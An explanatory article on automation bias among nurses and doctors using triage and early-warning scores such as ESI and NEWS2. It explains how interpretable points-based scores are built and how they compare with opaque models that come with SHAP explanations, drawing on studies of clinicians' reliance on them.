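# Automation bias among nurses and doctors using triage scores, and whether interpretable models reduce misuse

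## What triage scores do, and what it means to rely on them wrongly

A triage score is a number or category that ranks patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals use triage scores because they cannot treat everyone at once. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). A nurse may reach the score by following a flowchart or adding up points, or software may compute it from the patient's record. A nurse or doctor then has to decide how much to rely on the score, and can rely on it too much or too little.

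### Where hospitals use the scores

Emergency patients usually see a triage nurse first. In the United States, that nurse most likely uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the scale, says that 94% of US emergency departments use it. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives the share only as "over 70%".

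The nurse works through up to four questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, is level 1, and the questions stop. A patient who is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting all blood and urine tests as one kind and an X-ray as another. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level.

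Staff use the triage level mainly to decide who goes in next and who waits. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales also set a time within which a doctor should see the patient, but ESI does not.

Much of this is judgement, and nurses often get it wrong. Sax and colleagues compared the assigned levels with what later happened to patients in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They counted about a third of the levels as wrong, with 28.9% too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Their standard relies on hindsight, since it assumes that nurses could have known on a patient's arrival which tests and treatments would follow. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015) tested 69 Swiss triage nurses on case scenarios and found more errors in the other direction. The nurses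 rated 59.6% of cases correctly and 26.8% as not urgent enough. So there is plenty of room for a computed score to help, and nurses' unaided ratings are an imperfect standard for judging it.

Nurses in Singapore sort emergency patients into four categories, from P1 (life-threatening) to P4 (not an emergency). *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to add the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), which runs up to 59 points and estimates the risk of death. A SERP of 26 or more would suggest moving the patient up one category, and a lower score would suggest moving the patient down. The nurse would still make the final decision. This matters because the risk of dying within 30 days is different from the need for a doctor within ten minutes, and someone has to judge how one bears on the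 other.

On the wards, where patients already have beds, the worry is that nobody will notice a patient getting worse. Hospitals in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) widely use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and adds up points for abnormal findings.

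The NEWS total determines how soon to measure again and whom to call. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a patient needs observations at least every 12 hours with a total of 0, and at least every four to six hours with a total of 1 to 4. At 5 the interval drops to an hour and the nurse must inform the medical team immediately. At 7 or more, the college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) prescribes an urgent or emergency response by a team that includes staff with critical care skills. NHS England's *Resources to support the adoption of NEWS* (2019) cautions that a high score is not a diagnosis and that it may call for a different response in some patients, such as those at the end of life. England also has an early warning system for children in hospital, which emergency departments are starting to use this winter, according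 to Kirby's *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children* (2026).

In the third setting, software running in the background of the electronic record automatically estimates each patient's risk of deterioration or of sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and displays an alert when the risk crosses a threshold. Staff use the alert to decide whether to go to the bedside, start treatment or call for help, though hospital policy may leave them little choice about going to the bedside. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California interviewed for Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but bedside staff have to evaluate every one.

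A nurse who fills in a NEWS2 chart by hand sees each measurement before the total, while a nurse who receives an alert may see only the result. Much of the argument about simple scores depends on whether that difference changes what people do.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence supports. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Researchers later found the same tendency in medicine. Automation bias produces two kinds of error.

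A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, came close to one in a case reported in Scientific American. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The flag may have been right about sepsis, but it would have been a mistake to let it outweigh the evidence from the catheter.

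An omission error is a failure to act because the automated system gave no warning. In *Deciding with the machine*, Limongi (2026) sketches a typical scene in which a newly qualified nurse notices a patient getting subtly worse but delays telling anyone because "the system did not flag anything". Omission errors are harder to catch than commission errors, since they leave no order that a colleague might overhear and question.

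People also make mistakes without a computer, so measuring automation bias requires a comparison group that works without one. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug. The students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios when no software checked their work, and in 78% when the software was running but gave no warning. Only the difference of 29 percentage points can be attributed to the software's failure to warn them. False alarms had a larger effect: students left out a safe drug in 64% of scenarios when a false alert warned against it, compared with 7% when they had no software.

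### Appropriate reliance, over-reliance and disuse

Advice can be right or wrong, and a clinician can follow or reject it, which gives four cases. The names in brackets follow *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment on AI advice about used-car prices.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (correct adherence) | Disuse (detrimental overriding) |
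| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (detrimental adherence) | Appropriate reliance (corrective overriding) |

Reliance is appropriate when clinicians follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. A system's silence counts here as advice that nothing is the matter, so over-reliance includes both commission and omission errors. An override is any decision to depart from the score's recommendation, whether good or bad.

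A nurse can be highly accurate without relying on a triage score appropriately. A nurse who accepts every suggestion from software that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but will repeat all of the software's mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They also separate reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A doctor can distrust a score and still follow it because the protocol requires it.

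Agreement with the software is also weak evidence that a nurse relied on it. If the software suggests level 2 and the nurse assigns level 2, the nurse might have chosen it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares the advice with the user's first judgement and excludes cases where the two already matched. It then measures how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. Someone who always follows the software would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Both measures require a record of the person's judgement before they saw the advice, which is easy to get in an experiment but much harder on a busy ward.

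Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them tested novices, which is another reason to be careful with this literature. Evidence from nurses and doctors doing their own work is scarcer and deserves more weight.

The table also classifies reliance by results. A nurse who follows a well-tested score counts as over-relying if the score is wrong, even if such errors are rare and nothing at the bedside contradicted it. It would be odd to call that nurse biased, because automation bias requires giving too little weight to other evidence that was available or easy to get.

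### Misuse, disuse and misapplication

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" go back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on how people work with automation. They used "misuse" for over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that could have helped. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They used a third term, "abuse", for automating a job without regard to how people will then perform, which is a failure by designers and managers.

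*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates both sides of the distinction. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Alert fatigue is the hospital equivalent of this rejection. Limongi describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alerts, dismisses the next one by reflex.

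From here on, "misuse" covers misapplication as well as over-reliance. Misapplication means using a score on patients, inputs, thresholds or decisions it was not built or tested for. The Emergency Nurses Association gives an example from its own scale, the ESI. In crowded departments, nurses have tended to assign levels according to how many beds are free, when the level should reflect only the patient's condition. The scale is sound and nobody is deferring to a machine, but the next reader will assume the level reflects only the patient's condition. Over-reliance and misapplication have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

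### Interpretable models, opaque models and explanations

People who ask for "explainable" hospital software may want one of two different things. The first is an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a user can follow. Points-based scores are the simplest kind. Anyone with the NEWS2 chart and a set of observations can work out the total and see how many points each finding added. Machine learning can also produce interpretable models. For SERP, an algorithm chose the points from hospital records, but the finished score is still a sum. ESI is harder to classify, because anyone can follow the flowchart but two of its questions depend on what the nurse expects to happen.

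A model is opaque when users cannot follow its calculation, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a short formula can be opaque if it is secret. General-purpose AI models are an extreme case of complexity. They have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

People may instead be asking for an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. It might be a list of the findings that raised the patient's risk, a heat map over an X-ray, or a paragraph of generated text. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. The model itself stays opaque, and because the explanation is a separate calculation, it can be wrong even when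 the prediction is right. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that different explanation methods often conflict about the same model and the same case. A points-based score needs no separate explanation, because the list of points is the calculation.

### How to measure a score's accuracy

Four measures are common in this field. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the score flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have, or will have, the condition. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

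Nurses using ESI missed about one in three critically ill patients in Sax and colleagues' Californian data (a sensitivity of 66%).

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is the measure closest to what a nurse experiences, and it depends heavily on how rare the condition is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate, and that a score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 of the 980 patients who will be fine. Only 14% of the 114 alerts are correct, even though the sensitivity and specificity both looked respectable. A nurse on that ward who dismisses an alert will usually be right, but will sometimes overlook a patient who is going to deteriorate.

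### The question

Nurses and doctors would misuse simple points-based scores less than opaque models, with or without explanations, only if two conditions held. Clinicians who can check the sum would have to reject more of the wrong scores without also rejecting more of the right ones. They would also have to be less likely to apply the score to the wrong patient or decision. The second condition is far from obvious, since a score that anyone can add up in a minute is also easy to use on a patient it does not suit.

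## How a points-based score and an opaque model reach their numbers

A ward patient is breathing 22 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air, a systolic blood pressure of 105, a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 38.4°C. The patient is awake and not confused. A nurse can turn these observations into a score by hand, using a printed NEWS2 chart. Software built from hundreds of decision trees can also produce a score from them, but no nurse could repeat its calculation.

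### Scoring the patient with NEWS2

NEWS2 gives each observation 0 to 3 points, with more points the further it lies from the healthy range. The scoring table comes from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017).

| Observation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 8 or fewer | | 9 to 11 | 12 to 20 | | 21 to 24 | 25 or more |
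| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | 91 or lower | 92 to 93 | 94 to 95 | 96 or higher | | | |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | 83 or lower | 84 to 85 | 86 to 87 | 88 to 92, or higher if breathing ordinary air | 93 to 94 with extra oxygen | 95 to 96 with extra oxygen | 97 or higher with extra oxygen |
| Receiving extra oxygen | | Yes | | No | | | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 90 or lower | 91 to 100 | 101 to 110 | 111 to 219 | | | 220 or higher |
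| Pulse per minute | 40 or lower | | 41 to 50 | 51 to 90 | 91 to 110 | 111 to 130 | 131 or higher |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or lower | | 35.1 to 36.0 | 36.1 to 38.0 | 38.1 to 39.0 | 39.1 or higher | |

Most patients belong on scale 1 for oxygen. Scale 2 is for patients with confirmed lung failure of the type in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, because too much oxygen can harm them.

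The patient gets 2 points for breathing, 1 for oxygen saturation, 0 for being on air, 1 for blood pressure, 2 for pulse, 0 for being alert and 1 for temperature. The total is 7.

That total triggers an emergency response. The Royal College of Physicians says the nurse should inform a doctor who is at least a specialist registrar (a senior trainee), and the critical care team should include someone skilled in advanced airway management. Staff should monitor vital signs continuously and consider moving the patient to a higher-dependency unit or intensive care.

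None of the observations is extreme enough to score 3. The college prefers a sum because acute illness usually disturbs several measurements at once, and it points out that a patient can total 12 without scoring 3 on any of them.

The chart also shows that the total only just reached the threshold for an emergency response. With a pulse of 110, it would be 6, which calls for an urgent response. It would also be 6 if the patient belonged on scale 2, where an oxygen saturation of 95% on air scores 0.

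### Where the NEWS2 points came from

The college's development group reviewed the weights in existing warning scores and adjusted them based on its members' clinical opinion. It left out age because it saw no good reason to add what it called an arbitrary weighting, and it left out urine output because staff do not routinely measure it in most patients.

The thresholds were based on more data. The group examined how often each possible cut-off would trigger an alert and how well the score predicted death in hospital. It also considered workload, because an overly sensitive score would have overwhelmed hospitals. The college estimates that in a typical large acute hospital, about 20% of sets of observations may total 5 or more and about 10% may total 7 or more.

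The risk of death at a given NEWS2 total has to be measured by following up patients with that score, because the total is not itself a probability. The college cites an audit of 2,003 patients with sepsis in UK emergency departments, which used the original NEWS. Within 30 days, 5.5% of those with a first score of 0 to 4 had died, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or more. Risk rose with the total, but only slightly between the 5 or 6 group and the 7 or 8 group, although the prescribed response changes most between 6 and 7. The threshold between an "urgent" and an "emergency" response reflects a decision about how to use staff as much as it reflects patients' risk.

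### Learning the points from data

Developers can also derive the points from the records of past patients. Traditionally, they fit a logistic regression, a statistical formula that gives each finding a decimal weight, and then round the weights. For SAPS II, an intensive care score, the developers multiplied each weight by ten and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Rounding can distort a score. Suppose three findings have weights of 0.14 each and a fourth has a weight of 0.46. Together the three weigh 0.42, almost as much as the fourth. Multiplying each weight by ten and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the three findings 3 points in total and the fourth 5.

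Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, avoided the rounding step by searching directly among scores with whole-number weights. Their method, SLIM, looks for the score that makes this quantity as small as possible:

share of patients misclassified + C × number of findings used

The first part is the prediction loss. A patient counts as misclassified if the total falls on the wrong side of the cut-off. The second part is a penalty for complexity, weighted by a constant C that the developer chooses. If C is 0.01 and there are 1,000 past patients, the method adds a finding only if it corrects more than ten misclassifications. A tiny penalty on the size of the weights makes the method choose weights of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both would classify every patient identically.

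Developers can add their own rules, such as capping the weights at 5 or forbidding a score in which confusion lowers a patient's risk. An optimisation program then searches the permitted combinations.

SLIM produces a yes or no at one cut-off, but hospitals often want a risk for every total, so that they can choose the cut-off later or use several. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed RiskSLIM for that purpose. It uses the logistic function to convert a total into a probability. Profitlich and Sonntag (2019), in *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models*, write the conversion in this form:

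risk = 1 / (1 + e^(b − total))

Here e is about 2.718, and b is the total at which the risk is 50%. The method learns this constant along with the points.

A made-up triage score, for example, might give a patient 2 points for taking 25 or more breaths a minute, 2 for new confusion, 1 for a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and 1 for being 75 or older.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
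|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of deterioration | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

A 60-year-old with fast breathing and low blood pressure scores 3 points, which corresponds to a 27% risk. An 80-year-old with the same findings scores 4, which corresponds to a 50% risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, which changes the probability more in the middle of the table than at the ends.

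RiskSLIM also replaces the count of misclassified patients with the logistic loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to the actual outcome. Suppose two patients deteriorate, one with a total of 3 (a predicted risk of 27%) and the other with a total of 0 (a predicted risk of 1.8%). With a cut-off at 4, SLIM would count one error for each. The logistic loss is 1.3 for the first patient and 4.0 for the second. This pushes the method towards good calibration, which means that about 27% of the patients with a predicted risk of 27% do deteriorate.

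If the search runs to completion, it also produces a proof that no other score within the same limits fits the training data better. Ustun and Rudin consider this proof useful when a score performs poorly. Developers of a hand-built score cannot tell whether they chose bad points or allowed too few findings, but with the proof, they know that the limits caused the poor performance. The proof covers only the patients in the training data, so a hospital with different patients still needs to test the score on its own patients.

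Profitlich and Sonntag built a web page around RiskSLIM for kidney doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor picks an outcome, such as rejection of a transplant within a week, and some candidate findings, and the program returns a scoring table, usually with five to seven items. A doctor with no training in machine learning can therefore produce a new score, but judging whether it is any good takes more expertise.

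### Larger, faster and simpler scores

RiskSLIM becomes too slow for scores with many findings. FasterRisk (2022) is faster but does not prove that its score is optimal. It finds good decimal weights for a small set of findings, collects a pool of alternatives that predict about as well, and then searches for whole-number versions that stay close to the originals. It also learns a multiplier that sets how much each point is worth, which allows finer distinctions between findings.

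*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) extends FasterRisk into GroupFasterRisk. A score may divide one measurement, such as heart rate, into several bands, and FasterRisk counts each band separately. GroupFasterRisk can also cap the number of measurements, which better reflects a nurse's work. It can also make the points only rise or only fall as a measurement increases, so that noise in the data does not make a moderately low blood pressure look safer than a normal one.

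One of the resulting scores estimates the risk of death in intensive care from 15 measurements, and its totals can exceed 100. A total of 67 means a 50% risk and 77 means 74.5%, so ten points change the risk about as much as one point in the invented score above. The method produces many scores of nearly equal accuracy, and doctors can choose the one that makes the most medical sense. On data from 30,238 patients, the method took at most two hours on a laptop.

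AutoScore (2020) builds a points-based score in a series of simpler steps. It ranks the candidate variables with a random forest, which is itself an opaque model, then divides each chosen variable into bands and assigns points to each band. The random forest only helps choose the variables and is not part of the finished score.

AgentScore has the strictest format, with at most six yes-or-no rules worth one point each (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*). A large language model proposes the rules, including some that combine measurements. Ordinary software tests each rule on patient data and discards it if it predicts poorly by itself (an AUC below 0.60) or identifies nearly the same sick patients as a rule already in the pool. The language model then reviews the remaining rules for medical plausibility and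 assembles a checklist, which the software tests again. The language model receives only summary statistics, never individual records, and the finished checklist runs without it.

One AgentScore checklist predicts which intensive care patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure. It gives one point for each of four criteria: being on a ventilator, a heart rate at least 1.5 times the mean blood pressure, a high blood urea level, and a white cell count in the top quarter. Two points mean high risk. The language model contributed the heart-rate rule, whereas RiskSLIM and FasterRisk can use a ratio only if someone has defined it beforehand.

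Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk. The clinicians judged the AgentScore checklist easier to use at the bedside in 71% of comparisons and preferred it for deployment in 81%. Overall, 12 clinicians preferred AgentScore, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference.

The panel measured preferences rather than decisions. The researchers told the clinicians to assume that both scores were equally accurate, and nobody had to assess a patient or notice a wrong result. The clinicians also seemed to care about evidence at least as much as format. They averaged 2.7 on a five-point scale when asked whether they would trust an AI-generated scoring system, and 4.4 if the system had passed a test on 50,000 outside patients.

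### How many trees produce one prediction

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. An algorithm builds the tree by trying many questions on past patients and keeping the one that best separates those who deteriorated from those who did not. It then repeats this within each branch. Every path ends in a group of past patients, and the share of that group who deteriorated is the estimated risk for any new patient who follows the same path.

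A single tree is easy to read but often inaccurate. A random forest combines hundreds of them. The algorithm grows each tree from a different random sample of patients and considers only a few randomly chosen findings for each question, so that the trees make different mistakes. It then counts the trees' yes and no answers or averages their estimates. Gradient boosting, another common method, grows the trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs.

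Here is how three invented trees might handle the patient who scored 7 on NEWS2.

| Tree | Path that the patient follows | Past patients on that path who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 20 breaths a minute? Yes. Pulse above 110? Yes. | 30% |
| 2 | Systolic pressure below 100? No. Temperature above 38°C? Yes. | 12% |
| 3 | Oxygen saturation below 94%? No. Pulse above 120? No. | 6% |

The average is 16%, and that is the forest's prediction.

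Three short trees are still easy to follow, but the random forests in Zhu and colleagues' comparison had about a million parameters, while their own points-based scores had at most 82. Forests are also harder to follow because a finding has no fixed value in them. In NEWS2, a pulse of 112 adds 2 points whatever else is wrong with the patient. In the forest, the same pulse raises the first tree's estimate only because the patient is also breathing fast, and in the third tree it leads to the low-risk branch. A forest can therefore capture combinations of findings that a simple sum would miss, but nobody can write its calculation as a short list of points.

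### How SHAP derives a list of contributions

SHAP produces a list that looks rather like a set of points. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its average prediction over many patients, then divides that difference among the patient's findings.

Suppose that the average prediction is 4%, the prediction for this patient is 16%, and only breathing rate and pulse matter. With the breathing rate alone, the model would predict 8%. With the pulse alone, it would predict 6%. How much did each finding contribute? It depends on which one comes first:

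- If breathing rate comes first, it adds 4 percentage points (from 4% to 8%) and the pulse then adds 8 (from 8% to 16%).
- If the pulse comes first, it adds 2 (from 4% to 6%) and breathing rate then adds 10 (from 6% to 16%).

SHAP averages each input's contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Breathing rate gets 7 and pulse gets 5, and together with the starting value of 4 they add up to 16. The nurse might see a bar chart with "breathing rate +7" at the top and "pulse +5" below it.

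Seven findings can come in 5,040 orders, and dozens of findings have too many orders to check, so practical versions of SHAP use sampling or shortcuts based on the structure of trees. A forest also normally needs a value for every finding, so making a prediction with the breathing rate alone requires filling in the others. A common solution is to take the missing values from other patients and average the resulting predictions, but this can create combinations that no real patient would have. Different ways of filling the gaps can give different lists for the same patient and model.

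A SHAP value also works differently from a point on a chart. If the patient's pulse had been 110, the NEWS2 total would have been exactly 1 lower. The "+5" for pulse is an average over situations that mostly do not apply to this patient, so it does not mean that the prediction would fall by 5 if the pulse became normal. In the example, removing the information about the pulse while keeping the breathing rate lowers the prediction by 8.

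### What a nurse can check in each case

| Question | Points-based score | Tree ensemble | Tree ensemble with a SHAP list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the measurements correct? | Yes, for every item | Only if the screen displays them | For the items on the list |
| Is the calculation correct? | Yes, by adding up the points | No | No |
| What would change the result? | Yes, by looking at the neighbouring band | Only by rerunning the software with other values | Not from the list |
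| What has the score left out? | Yes, anything not on the chart | Only if the developer publishes the inputs | Not reliably, since the list may show only the largest contributions |
| Are the weights right for this kind of patient? | No | No | No |

A SHAP list is most useful for spotting a bad input. If "breathing rate +7" heads the list and the patient is breathing normally, someone has probably entered the wrong number. The list doesn't help check the forest's reasoning, because the contributions add up to the prediction whether or not it is right.

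Knowing what the score leaves out may matter most. NEWS2 gives no points for severe pain or very low urine output. A nurse worried about either can see that the total does not include it and raise the concern separately. The college tells staff that clinical concern should always override NEWS when a professional thinks a patient needs more care. With an opaque model that uses dozens of inputs, the nurse may not know whether the prediction already accounts for the worrying sign.

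The last row of the table applies to simple scores too. Clinicians can't verify at the bedside that a pulse of 112 should score 2 points, because that requires outcome data from many patients. A nurse can therefore add up a badly designed score correctly and still get a misleading result.

An interpretable score can still be opaque to the nurse using it. Many hospitals now calculate NEWS2 electronically, so a nurse may see the total without adding up the points. The 15-measurement score from GroupFasterRisk contains around 50 separate numbers. Someone investigating an error could follow every step, but a nurse with eight patients probably would not. Experiments can test whether nurses check a score when they have the chance.

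### How much accuracy simple scores give up

The fairest comparisons run different models on the same patients. Zhu and colleagues used intensive care records from the MIMIC III database to build scores that predict death in hospital, then tested them on eICU, a separate database that covers many US hospitals. The comparison included three established scores, OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IV. APACHE IV uses 142 variables, far too many for anyone to calculate the score by hand, although it is not a machine-learning model.

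| Score | Variables | AUC on MIMIC III | AUC on eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | – | 0.871 |

On the eICU dataset, the 15-variable score had an AUROC 0.012 lower than APACHE IV's. In 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it would rank 12 more pairs in the wrong order than APACHE IV would.

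Choosing the points well mattered more than adding variables. GroupFasterRisk beat OASIS by 0.039 when both used 10 variables, while going from 10 variables to 40 gained only another 0.020. Complex scores can also be harder to apply. APACHE IV has no figure for MIMIC III because that database lacked the admission diagnoses the score requires.

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, random forests, which are opaque models, had the highest AUC. The simple scores came close, and the researchers describe them as comparable. They designed the method they were testing, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

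AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients by risk, so a score with a good AUC can still give badly wrong probabilities. SAPS II ranked patients fairly well on MIMIC III but predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. For the 15-variable score, the predicted and actual numbers of deaths were almost equal. A doctor who took the SAPS II percentages at face value would have been far too pessimistic, even though the score is easy to add up.

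AgentScore is a test of how far simplification can go. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks, such as predicting death in patients with heart failure or long stays in intensive care. They report these average AUCs:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |

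Six one-point rules therefore performed almost as well as more flexible models. But a person could in principle read every model in the table, so the results do not show how much better a random forest would have performed. The researchers do not expect AgentScore to outperform opaque models consistently.

The comparison also favors AgentScore in one respect. To make the formats similar, the researchers limited FasterRisk and RiskSLIM to weights of −1, 0 and +1 in the accuracy test, although both methods normally use larger whole numbers. FasterRisk lost that test. It also lost the preference test, partly because the scores shown to the 18 clinicians had weights such as +3 and +5, which some of them complained about. AutoScore had no such limit and did better than AgentScore on six of the eight tasks.

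In both studies, the simple scores and the methods they were compared with used the same kind of data, tables of measurements, laboratory results and diagnoses. An opaque model could have a larger advantage if it also used nurses' notes or a minute-by-minute heart trace, which a short list of points cannot easily include. Neither study tested NEWS2, whose weights are based on clinical opinion. If the results for OASIS and SAPS II carry over to NEWS2, a hospital could get a somewhat more accurate score by learning the points from data, and nurses could still add it up by hand.

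## Why clinicians defer to a score

A nurse may not check a NEWS2 total even when it would take only a minute. Some of the reasons involve attention, effort and confidence, and a score that is easier to check might help with those. Other reasons involve hospital rules and the chain of command, and the score's format may make little difference to them.

### Attention moves to other work

Suppose software monitors every patient on a ward for signs of deterioration. The nurses still have to give medicines and change dressings, which the software can't do. Watching for deterioration starts to look like duplicated work, so they do less of it.

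In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of this shift, which researchers call complacency. They found that it occurs when people handle several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, describes how people mentally hand over both the task and the responsibility for it to the system.

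Complacency leads mainly to omission errors. When the software raises no alert, a nurse who has stopped checking never collects the other evidence that might reveal a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that similar lapses of attention contribute to automation bias, which researchers had tended to treat as a separate problem of decision-making. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. If so, having a second nurse look at the same screen is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Most of this research comes from outside health care, though, so training for hospital staff needs separate testing.

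### Checking takes effort

If a score is wrong for one in every 20 patients and takes three minutes to check, a nurse who checks it every time will spend an hour for each error found, or more if checking misses some errors. Skipping the check can be reasonable on a busy shift, even though some errors will get through.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, to see whether people over-rely more on advice that is harder to check. They rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output in each task. They found automation bias even when people had only one task to do, contrary to the prevailing view among human factors researchers that it occurs only when people juggle several. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was difficult to verify.

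This is probably the best psychological argument for points-based scores, since adding up seven small numbers is an easy check. A nurse can quickly confirm that a patient's NEWS2 total is 7, but confirming it doesn't make it easier to decide whether the patient needs intensive care. The evidence is also patchy. Lyell and Coiera note that studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested it statistically against a control condition.

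### Workload and time pressure

Clinicians may defer more to a score when they are tired or hurried. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the factors that influence this bias. Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to multitasking in particular. Lyell and Coiera think the mental load of the decision is what matters, whether or not the person has other tasks.

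These views can be reconciled. A ward nurse with eight patients may miss a deterioration because their attention is elsewhere, while a doctor with a single difficult case may accept the software's diagnosis because working it out again is hard. However, experiments have not consistently found the expected effect of load. In the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, Lyell and colleagues also varied the complexity of the task and interrupted some of the students. Neither complexity nor interruptions made a difference to automation bias.

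In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them qualified pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model was real, and it was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

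Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test requires that share of tumour cells. They looked for cases in which someone made a correct estimate alone, then changed it to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
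| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
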